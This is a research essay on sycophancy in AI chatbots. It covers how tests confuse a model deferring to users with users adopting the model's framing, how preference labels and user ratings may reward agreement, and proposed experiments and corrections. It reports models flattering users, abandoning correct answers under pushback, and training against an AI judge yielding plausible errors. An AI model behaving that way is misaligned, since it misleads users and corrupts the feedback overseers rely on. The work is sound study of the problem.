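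If they do, training could exploit it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that a model trained against an AI judge with no reference answer learns to produce errors that the judge finds plausible. A burnout plan will probably look plausible to a judge that has just read five turns about burnout. Unlike the manager, though, the same judge can compare the two answers again without having read the earlier turns.

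## Can a sycophancy test tell who moved toward whom?

In the manager's conversation, the chatbot introduced the diagnosis that the user later stated. A researcher who read only the fifth turn might record a case of sycophancy, because the chatbot endorses the user's diagnosis even though the facts don't establish it. Whether a sycophancy test produces this error depends mainly on whether the researchers or a live user chose the user's messages.

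### Answers with and without the user's opinion

The simplest tests ask a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion attached, and check whether the answer changes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried several versions on five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When the user suggested a wrong answer but said she wasn't sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also judged a poem or an argument more favorably if the user said she liked it. When she credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often went along with it, although they could name the right one if asked.

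An older test, which Perez and colleagues introduced in 2022, has no neutral version. Each prompt describes a user with certain political, philosophical or scientific views and asks the model to pick one of two positions. The score is the share of answers that match the user's views, so 50% is neutral. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three small open models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. The finished versions' answers matched the user's views 92 to 94% of the time.

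In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested how information about the user affects sycophancy. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim, and counted a reply as sycophantic only if it accepted a claim that called for correction. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of sycophantic replies by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation also raised the rate, even one with a different user, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly.

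In all these tests, a script fixes the user's opinion, so nothing the model writes can change it. If the user's opinion and the model's become more alike, the model's must have changed.

### Pushing back on an answer

Other tests let the model answer and then challenge it. Sharma's team used "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. SycEval, a test from 2025, uses four increasingly strong rebuttals. It counts regressive changes, from right to wrong, separately from changes from wrong to right. In Yang's study, the regressive rate for the finished models was between 43% and 68%.

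Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, examined what such rates leave out, using eleven commercial models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed a question, an answer and one line of pushback, then asked for the answer again. In a control, they deleted only the pushback. The control matters because models sometimes change their answers when simply asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on long calculations.

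On moral questions, the models that gave way to a contrary opinion mostly differed from those that gave way to a bare challenge. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01.

| Model | Extra changes of verdict after a contrary opinion | After a mild challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38 points | 5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26 points | 4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 points | 22 points |
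| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 points | 15 points |

A developer could therefore rank the same models in a very different order by changing one sentence of the script. *Not One Belief* (2026) also separates the two kinds of pushback on factual questions.

A model that changes its answer isn't always deferring to the user. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to pushback by redoing the calculation, and 85 to 94% of the replies with visible work ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often switched without showing any work, and when given a contrary opinion, it was more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. A test that measures only how often answers change would not distinguish between these behaviors.

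Tests that apply pressure over many turns have the same limitation. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) applied eight turns of pressure to models that reason in writing before they answer. The strong reasoners most often failed by keeping their written reasoning correct while changing the final answer to a wrong one. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) objects that multi-turn studies record only whether a model changed its answer or kept it, though it can do either in very different ways.

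### Accepting the user's framing

The test closest to the manager's case is ELEPHANT, which Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built for advice questions with no single right answer. GPT-4o labels whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance, or accepts the user's framing. The score for each behavior is the tested model's rate minus the rate for people who answered the same questions.

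| Share of replies to open-ended advice questions | Average of 11 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the user's feelings | 72% | 22% |
| Avoid clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accept the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

In one example, a user wrote that they seemed to have a "psycho girlfriend". One model accepted the label and replied that the girlfriend might be showing concerning behaviors. GPT-5 suggested setting labels aside and asked what had been happening. The manager's chatbot would have done better to treat its own word "burnout" the same way.

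Accepting a framing is often reasonable, and humans did so 60% of the time. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a rival test, found that the framing measure also flagged many correct replies when researchers varied the delivery style.

ELEPHANT's fourth measure tests whether a model sides with whoever is asking, without having to decide which framing is right. It uses 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side, then asked every model for a verdict on both versions. On average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of conflicts.

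### What the labels reward

The claim that preference labels reward agreement with the user goes back largely to the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They then predicted the labels with

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

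φ is 1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if neither does, and α is the feature's weight. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but its effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The labels also rewarded truthfulness.

The same team wrote replies to 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the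 experiment shows that good writing can mislead an independent judge, not that people reward agreement with their own views.

Later work has found a weaker and more uneven preference. Bhattacharjee's team, at Meta, graded how far answers agreed with the user in three datasets. Ties were the most common result. When one answer agreed more with the user, people chose it 59% of the time in Bai's data and in Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares models. They chose it 52% of the time in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. In the Bradley–Terry formula, these shares correspond to reward differences of roughly 0.35 and 0.10.

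Some of that preference is deserved, because the gap was often largest when the user was right. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the results differed sharply between datasets. The more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3 in Bai's data, but in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. The results seem to depend a good deal on who the judges are and what they think their job is.

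Cheng and colleagues measured framing separately from validation. In advice questions from three preference datasets, 38% of preferred answers and 33% of rejected ones validated the user, while 18% of preferred answers and 19% of rejected ones accepted the user's framing. The two framing rates were equal in Bai's data. So there is little sign that labels reward a model for accepting the user's framing. The comparison did not test whether labels reward a model for keeping its own framing.

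A model's sycophancy also doesn't reliably show what its labels rewarded. Yang's team tested their three models after each training stage and found that most of the sycophancy was present before any preference training. The preference stage raised it in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the others. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' finding that training amplifies agreement only where the reward favors it. But the models are small, and much of the text they learned to imitate came from larger models that had already gone through preference training, so other people's labels may have influenced the small models indirectly.

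None of these analyses separates the views that users brought to a conversation from those they picked up in it. This matters for Bai's data because the workers who chose the answers had been talking with the model. If a worker adopted a view from the model's first answer and repeated it, a later answer with the same view would count as matching the user's beliefs. Some of the reward for agreeing with users could therefore be a reward for agreeing with the model's own earlier answers.

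### Counting agreement at the end

Suppose a researcher collects 100 long conversations on disputed questions and finds that 80 end in agreement. In those 80, it can matter a lot whether the chatbot moved toward the user or the user toward the chatbot.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| User and model agreed from the start | 50 |
| The model moved to the user's view | 10 |
| The user moved to the model's view | 20 |
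| They still disagreed at the end | 20 |

A measure that knows only the initial and final agreement subtracts 50 from 80 and reports 30 cases of sycophancy. The model gave way in only 10, and some of those users may have had a good argument. In general, the measure reports

apparent sycophancy = conversations where the model moved + conversations where the user moved

The score also distorts comparisons between models. A second model that gives way in 25 conversations and persuades 5 users also scores 30, though it gives way two and a half times as often as the first. And if a new version of the first model persuades 10 users instead of 20, its score falls to 20. The developer would report a one-third drop in sycophancy even though the model gave way just as often as before.

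To avoid this, a researcher needs both parties' positions at the start and at the end, which conversation logs seldom contain. The manager doesn't fit the table because she began with no diagnosis. Blevins scores the two directions separately in real logs, but only for wording. Since models over-converge toward their users' language, the model's share of the movement could well be larger than in this example, but nobody knows the proportions in real conversations.

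| Kind of test | Can the user move during the test? |
|---|---|
| One scripted message, with or without an opinion | No |
| Scripted pushback | No |
| Both sides of the same conflict | No |
| Fixed conversation history, then a scripted message | No |
| Live conversation with a simulated user | Yes, if the simulated user adapts |
| Logs of real conversations | Yes |
| Ratings by users | Yes, before they give the rating |

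The simulated user is usually another language model, which may itself drift toward the tested model's words. Bhattacharjee's team kept every message fixed, partly so that no simulated user could adapt.

Scripted messages avoid the problem only within the conversation. If the manager opens a new chat next month by asking how to help another "burned-out" employee, her message could end up in a test like ELEPHANT as an example of a user's framing, with no record that she learned that framing from a chatbot. A model that accepts the word without questioning it may still deserve to be marked down.

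### When the model agrees with itself

Suppose the manager writes, "Since he's burned out, should I take him off the late shift?" and the chatbot says yes. A judge applying ELEPHANT's framing question would probably flag this reply because it accepts an unsupported premise in her message. But the chatbot is only being consistent with its own diagnosis from four turns earlier, and it might have given the same advice if she had never repeated that diagnosis.

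Huang and Zhang's experiments indicate how strong this consistency is. They took moral questions on which a model usually gave one verdict but occasionally the other, inserted the less common verdict into the conversation as the model's own earlier answer, and asked again without any pushback. When the earlier answer was a bare verdict, the model returned to its usual one about 53% as often as it would have if it had ignored that answer. When the earlier answer included a paragraph of reasons, it returned only 37 to 40% as often. A model that would otherwise switch back 70% of the time would therefore do so about 37% of the time after a bare verdict and about 27% after a reasoned one. A chatbot that has explained at length why the employee seems burned out should likewise tend to keep saying so.

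A simple count can also err in the opposite direction, by overstating deference. When the user expressed a contrary opinion, nine of ten models dropped the unusual verdict much more often than in the control, by 33 to 77 points. But they did so almost regardless of what the user said, so they were mostly returning to the answer they normally gave.

Deleting the manager's sentence, as in Huang and Zhang's control, would show how much the chatbot's agreement depended on her. If it recommends a lighter load just as often without the words "since he's burned out", it isn't deferring to her. Its recommendation may still be wrong, which is just as bad for her employee, but the fix is different. A developer who treats this as sycophancy might train the chatbot to contradict users more, when it needs training to reconsider its own guess.

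### Judges who take the same things for granted

Because automated judges do most of the scoring, researchers check their labels against human ones. For each of ELEPHANT's measures, three experts labeled 150 examples after a pilot round in which they discussed their disagreements. GPT-4o matched the majority label at least 83% of the time. Three members of Bhattacharjee's team labeled 299 examples and discussed conflicts before settling their labels. Their automated judge matched the majority on 92% of the examples. Discussion corrects careless errors, but it can also spread one person's reading to the others.

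High agreement among judges does not rule out an assumption they all share. A judge who thinks of three weeks of tiredness as burnout will see nothing to challenge in the manager's message and will pass a reply that accepts it. Someone who has spent months with a chatbot that describes tiredness this way may be more likely to see it as burnout. There is no direct evidence that this has affected a sycophancy test. Cheng and colleagues got similar scores when they replaced GPT-4o with other models, but that check would miss an assumption that all the models share. In the annotation experiments with quotes about vaccines, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 agreed with each other more than either did with unaided people.

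Such judges would undercount sycophancy about framing, while a measure that ignores direction overcounts it. These errors could cancel out. If the judges missed 20 of the 30 apparent cases in the invented count, regardless of who had moved, they would report the correct total of 10. But on average, the user would have moved in about 7 of those 10.

Testing a model with users who hold opposing views depends less on what the judge believes. A researcher could give a model the same facts about the employee twice, once from a manager who suspects burnout and once from a manager who suspects trouble sleeping. If the model endorses each manager's theory, it is following the user, but if it diagnoses burnout both times, it has its own framing. The judge can distinguish these results without knowing what is wrong with the employee.

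### Satisfaction after agreement

User ratings are the measure least able to show who moved toward whom, because people tend to be pleased when a conversation ends in agreement. Suppose that users in the invented count give a thumbs-up to 60% of the conversations that end in agreement and 40% of the rest. With 80 agreements, the overall rate is 56%. If the 20 users who changed their minds had kept their original views, there would be 60 agreements and a rate of 52%. The model gains four points by persuading those users, whether or not it was right, and would have gained the same four points by giving way to them.

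*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people rate agreement highly. In one experiment, 804 people read about a personal conflict in which most outsiders blamed the person asking for advice. They read an AI reply that either took that person's side or didn't, and answered questions as if they were that person. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to affirm the user's actions or not to.

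| Affirming AI compared with the other AI | Read a reply | Talked with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

People also trusted the affirming AI more and were more willing to use it again. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes other experiments in which participants rated sycophantic models as less biased. A developer who asked users which model was fairer might therefore pick the more sycophantic one.

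These experiments show that a chatbot's reply can affect how people judge their own conduct, but not that users adopt a view the model introduced. The researchers designed the affirming chatbot to move toward the user by taking the user's side. The results compare two groups after the conversation, so the gap could arise because one group became surer of itself, the other became less sure, or both. Also, nobody chose between a later answer that kept the chatbot's view and one that reopened the question.

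The withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved real ratings on a far larger scale. OpenAI said that adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Small user trials before the release had looked good, and OpenAI had no release test that tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI believed user feedback had probably made the problem worse, but it did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the thumbs data. OpenAI's account describes a model that moved toward its users, and users who liked it, but contains no evidence that the users had first moved toward the model. A thumbs-up doesn't record whose idea the answer agreed with, so a manager pleased to hear her own theory confirmed would have sent OpenAI the same signal as a manager pleased with a theory she got from ChatGPT.

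## How could the bias be tested for and reduced?

Researchers can't tell from a rating alone where the rater's opinion came from, but they can find out by deciding in advance what the chatbot will tell the rater. Yakura and colleagues did this with single words, assigning "mug" to some people and "cup" to others. No published experiment seems to have done the same with framings and then had people choose between whole answers.

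### A direct experiment

The experiment needs a few dozen short cases like the manager's, each with two framings that fit the facts equally well. For example, if an employee has been tired for three weeks, the chatbot could treat this as burnout or as a sleep problem. With only one case, the result might only reflect what people think about burnout. Separate volunteers would rate how well each framing fits, and the researchers would drop the cases where one fits clearly better.

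The researchers would then take these steps:

1. Randomly assign raters to three groups. One group discusses the case with a chatbot that describes it as burnout in its early turns, and another with a chatbot that describes it as a sleep problem. The third reads the facts but sees no conversation. The two chatbots write equally long replies and add no facts.
2. Show every rater the same request for help in preparing to talk with the employee. It restates the facts in neutral words and stands alone, so neither answer gains merit by continuing a conversation.
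3. Have every rater judge the same pairs of answers, in random order. The researchers write each answer in four versions, which assume either burnout or a sleep problem and either include or omit a useful step. In some extra pairs, one answer leaves the cause open, as the manager's answer B did.
4. Invite the raters back a week later to judge more pairs, without a chatbot.

The result to estimate is the shift toward the familiar framing, measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

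log-odds of choosing the burnout answer = m + c × E

E is 1 after the burnout conversation, −1 after the sleep conversation and 0 with no prior conversation. Each pair has its own m, which accounts for the pair's topic and the merits of its two answers, and c is the contamination. If 55% of the burnout group and 45% of the sleep group choose the burnout answer, their log-odds are +0.20 and −0.20, so c is 0.20. Comparing both groups with the third, which had no prior conversation, shows whether the two framings shift choices equally.

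Varying the quality of the answers makes c easier to interpret. If omitting the useful step lowers an answer's log-odds by 0.40, a familiar framing offsets half of that reduction.

Random assignment rules out most real learning as an explanation for differences between the groups. The framings fit equally well and the chatbots add no facts, so one group could not have learned from the conversations that the employee is burned out while the other learned that he sleeps badly. As a check, the researchers could add cases where the facts fit one framing better, such as an employee who dreads coming to work. They could also show some raters the alternative framing before asking them to choose, which would apply the criterion for learning proposed earlier.

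In the second session, half of the pairs should be new, because people may repeat a choice they remember. Some of the new pairs should concern a different tired employee, to test whether people apply the framing to new cases. If c has fallen from 0.20 to 0.10, half of the shift has carried over.

### How many judgments it would take

The required sample depends on the difference the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

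n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgments, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that choose the burnout answer.

| Comparison | Shares choosing the burnout answer | Judgments per group |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout conversation and no conversation | 55% and 50% | 1,560 |
| Burnout conversation and sleep conversation | 55% and 45% | 390 |
| Burnout conversation and no conversation, with a shift as small as in Juzek and Ward's abstracts | 52.4% and 50% | 6,800 |

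The two groups move in opposite directions, so comparing them with each other takes a quarter of the judgments needed to compare either group with people who saw no conversation. The researchers would still need the larger sample to learn how far each group has moved.

If each rater gives several judgments, the study needs more judgments in total, because those from the same rater are not independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction for clustered data, which multiplies the sample size by 1 + (k − 1) × ρ, where k is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 2,960 judgments instead of 1,560, or roughly 300 people. At the £9 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM participants, half-hour sessions for 900 people would cost about £4,000 in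 wages.

The second session would be more expensive because detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many judgments, and some raters won't come back.

The experiment could overstate the bias, because raters have weaker opinions about an invented employee than a manager has about her own. It could also understate the bias, because a few turns expose raters to the chatbot's framing much less than months of use would.

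### What existing data can show

Existing preference data could give a first indication of the bias with less effort. An audit requires records of who made each judgment, when, and what that person had already read, but datasets rarely include the reading history.

Several public datasets have some of this information. LMSYS (2023), the group that started Chatbot Arena, released 33,000 conversations with votes, and its successor LMArena (2025) released 140,000 more. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, the dataset whose annotators favored long and formatted answers. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous models.

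| Dataset | Who judged | Timing | Most useful for comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pseudonymous ID and profile | Date and length of each conversation | People with different past use of chatbots |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | Anonymized user ID | Time of each vote | A person's early and late votes |
| LMArena, 2025 | Session ID | Order of votes in a session | Votes after different earlier answers |
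| MultiPref | Annotator ID | Time spent on each judgment | Habits of individual annotators |
| Compar:IA | No user ID | Turn at which the user voted | Short and long conversations |

If exposure changes raters, their late labels should favor the model's habits more than their early ones. Arena votes from April to June 2023 allow this comparison. But the models and the questions also changed over those months, and people may have become better judges with practice. Those who kept voting may also differ from those who stopped. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena data reflect people's decisions both to use the site and to vote.

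Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend controlling for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. If drift remains and matches signs of what raters had been exposed to, they would count it as support for their hypothesis. For a causal claim, they would want detailed data on individual raters or controlled experiments. A more direct check is to have the same person judge the same pair early on and again later. Ghafouri and colleagues found that widely used datasets rarely contain such repeats, and suggest that even a small set would help. A developer could add a few old pairs to each rater's weekly batch with little extra work.

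PRISM covers too short a period for this, since participants took about 70 minutes on average to complete the whole task. The researchers asked beforehand how often people used language models, so auditors could compare the 7% who reported daily use with people who had never used one, though these groups probably also differ in age, work and enthusiasm for AI. Participants also stated what they wanted from a model before they talked with any, and these statements correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. Exposure might have contributed to the weak correlation, but Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the model or the task design could explain it.

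Another audit would compare the preferences of people who chatted with a model and people who only read conversations. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators read multi-turn conversations they had not held and compared only the last answers. If people in PRISM or Chatbot Arena favored continuity more than these readers did, taking part in the conversation might be the reason. But the datasets also differ in their raters, prompts, models and instructions. The comparison would also miss any bias that comes from reading alone, because the annotators had read the model's earlier turns too.

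*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 votes from a single site, Compar:IA, and found that users cared less about bold text in longer conversations. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 30% higher odds of winning after a single turn and 7% higher odds after several. Adjusting for length and language reduced these figures to 16% and 3%. The advantage of a varied vocabulary barely changed, from 16% to 14%.

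People may stop noticing formatting once they have seen a lot of it, in which case exposure would work against the model's habits. But users choose whether to continue the conversation, and those with harder questions may continue more often and care less about bold text. Without user IDs, the researchers also couldn't check whether a few people cast many of the votes.

A third approach is to test whether people who reuse a model's term then choose answers that contain it. An auditor would look for conversations in which the user repeated a word the assistant introduced, such as "burnout", and then chose between two answers, only one of which used the word. However, a user may repeat "burnout" because she has good reason to think it correct, and choose the answer that uses it for the same reason, in which case the reuse would predict her choice without having caused it.

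LMArena's data come closer to an experiment. After each vote, the site picks two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. About 42,000 votes, or roughly 30%, followed an earlier vote in the same session. Two of Google's Gemini models did better in these later votes when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model.

This could be a preference for continuity, but there are at least two other explanations. Gemini models may write better answers when they continue text like their own, which is how LMArena interprets the result. Someone who has just chosen a Gemini answer also probably likes Gemini's style already. The same analysis gave mixed results for OpenAI's models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) has a related problem, because Arena votes can't separate voters' taste for traits that related models share from the effect of two answers resembling each other.

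Arena sites could remove one of these problems by continuing the chat from a randomly chosen answer instead of the winning one, as Meta's team did in its live chats. The voter's taste would then not affect which answer the chat continues from, though some users would dislike continuing from an answer they had rejected.

### Recording a view before the chatbot answers

Before her first message, the manager could write down how likely she thinks burnout is and what kind of help she wants. The developer could then check whether her later choice differs from what she wrote. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a similar design. People made 50 predictions, saw advice from several AI systems, and could then change their answers. The paper's "switch fraction" is the share of cases in which people changed their first answer to match the AI's.

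Some annotation projects already work in this order. In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), a project at the language-learning company Duolingo, annotators labeled sentences on their own before anyone consulted a language model's labels. The team chose this order partly because of experiments by Choi and Schroeder in which annotators moved toward GPT-4's suggestions. The team did not compare the results with those of the opposite order, so the project shows that the method is practical but not how much bias it prevents.

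*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that people make fewer of an AI's mistakes if they never see its suggestions. When the AI suggested a wrong label without an explanation, professional tutors were wrong 66% of the time and crowdworkers about 76%. The experts in this study therefore resisted wrong suggestions only a little better than the crowdworkers did, a comparison Schroeder and colleagues had left open.

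Having people record their own view first is weaker protection, because they still see the AI's answer. Participants in Vicente and Matute's study followed bad advice just as often when they had practiced alone beforehand. The recorded views may therefore be more useful for measuring the bias than for preventing it.

The form for recording a view should let people say that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated this response, though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them somewhat more willing to withhold judgment, but still far less willing than people without AI. Developers can't easily pay for accuracy on questions like the manager's, which have no answer key.

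Recording a view adds only a question or two per conversation for paid raters, but ordinary users may find it annoying. It could also make people defend a first impression after the chatbot has given them a good reason to change it.

Where raters need an AI's help, developers could show them evidence instead of conclusions. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with people who fact-checked AI answers with the help of an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence.

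A developer who tries such methods should measure how often raters correct the AI's errors, as well as their average accuracy. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters. With the kinds of AI assistance they tested, raters corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

### Fresh raters

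Developers could let the manager hold the conversation and have someone else compare the answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* shows that annotators can compare answers in other people's conversations on a large scale, but an outsider who reads five turns about burnout has also seen the chatbot's diagnosis. To avoid this, developers would have to give new raters a neutral summary of the facts instead of the conversation. Even these raters would be new only to this conversation, because they would still use chatbots at home.

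Raters who haven't seen the conversation may judge later answers less accurately. If the manager has already asked her employee what is wrong and got no reply, a summary that leaves this out makes answer B look better than it is. They also can't tell whether an answer repeats advice the user has rejected. There seems to be no study of how much accuracy raters lose without the conversation, but the loss could easily be larger than a bias of a few percentage points.

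Fresh raters therefore make more sense as a check on a sample of labels than as a replacement for all of them. A developer with 100,000 comparisons could also send 5% of them, or 5,000, to fresh raters. If only one pair in ten contains one response that keeps the earlier framing and one that doesn't, this yields 500 useful comparisons, enough to detect a shift of about 9 percentage points. Choosing 5,000 pairs that all differ in this way would make a shift of about 3 points detectable. Someone would then have to read a sample of the disagreements, because the original rater may have had a good reason for their choice that the fresh rater didn't know.

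### Rewording answers and mixing models

If familiar words cause the bias, developers could have a language model replace them before anyone compares the answers, for example by changing "burnout" to "tiredness" in both. This would require one extra step per answer and some human checking. It would not remove the framing, since answer A would still assume that the employee has too much work, and rewriting that assumption would change the advice. The rewording could also erase a real advantage, for example by replacing "median" with "average". The label would also apply to the reworded answers, but the developer wants to train on the originals.

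No one appears to have tested this method on preference labels. The closest evidence comes from statistical adjustment, in which researchers estimate how much voters favor features such as bold text and subtract that from each model's score. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and language, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten ranks, but the adjusted ranking did not agree better with independent tests of ability. Adjusting for formatting alone slightly lowered the agreement on all seven tests, though each difference could be due to chance. Better models may format their answers more clearly, so the adjustment may remove some quality along with the bias. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating the two requires an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed.

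Mixing several models into each rater's workload could make the bias less one-sided, though it would not reduce raters' exposure to chatbot framings. Suppose the models describe tired employees as burned out 80% of the time and as short of sleep 20% of the time. If both framings influence raters equally, the net bias toward "burned out" would be 60% of what it would be if every response used that framing. The benefit would be smaller if the models have similar habits, as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 did in Schroeder's experiment. Mixing also makes the labels less useful, because developers mainly want judgments of the model they are training.

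### Logging exposure and correcting for it

Developers could instead accept some bias and try to subtract it. For this they would need to log which models each rater has used, for how long, and what the assistant wrote earlier in the conversation. They could then fit

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + c × E)

where E now measures how much more the rater had seen of A's framing than of B's. After estimating c, they would train the chatbot on r alone.

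Logging is easy for paid raters, but the estimate is reliable only if exposure is unrelated to skill. If the most experienced raters are also the best judges, the correction will remove some of their expertise. Assigning raters to models at random would largely solve this. For ordinary users, logging reduces privacy. Termignon and colleagues deliberately run Compar:IA without accounts, which makes it easier to join but prevents anyone from following a user over time.

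Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) briefly discusses biases in human feedback and mentions two general responses. Developers can avoid situations where the bias is extreme, or correct for it by "inverting" a model of human behavior, which means working backward from raters' choices to what they would have preferred without the bias. In the manager's case, exposed raters choose answer A 57% of the time, a log-odds of about 0.3. If c is 0.8, subtracting it leaves −0.5, or a 38% chance that an unexposed rater would choose A.

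The paper does not test this, and a wrong value of c would create a new bias. If c were really 0.3, the two answers would be equally good, and subtracting 0.8 would unfairly count against the burnout plan.

One way to estimate c is to include items with known answers. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests comparing people's feedback with a reference set that already has labels, then applying the estimated bias to new feedback. The equally good pairs from the proposed experiment could serve as the reference set for framing. The paper also warns that people may judge the same thing differently at different stages of an interaction, so an estimate from the first turn may not hold for the fifth.

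Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested a method that gives suspicious labels less weight instead of subtracting a fixed amount. A language model estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the label gets the weight

weight = σ(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the threshold and k sets how sharply the weight falls around it. With an invented threshold of 0.5 and a k of 10, a label with a D of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05.

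The researchers used questions designed to provoke known errors, such as judging a detailed story more probable than the same story with fewer details. They simulated biased raters by marking the wrong answer as preferred in three out of four pairs. Models trained with the weights chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without them, and did not get worse at unrelated tasks.

These questions had correct answers, and no real raters took part. As with the penalty on agreement, a developer would need a reliable way to recognize which cases need correction. The method also relies on the chosen answer rather than the rater's history, so it might discount every vote for a burnout plan, including votes from managers whose employees really are burned out. Or the judge might also treat three weeks of tiredness as burnout and give the manager's label full weight.
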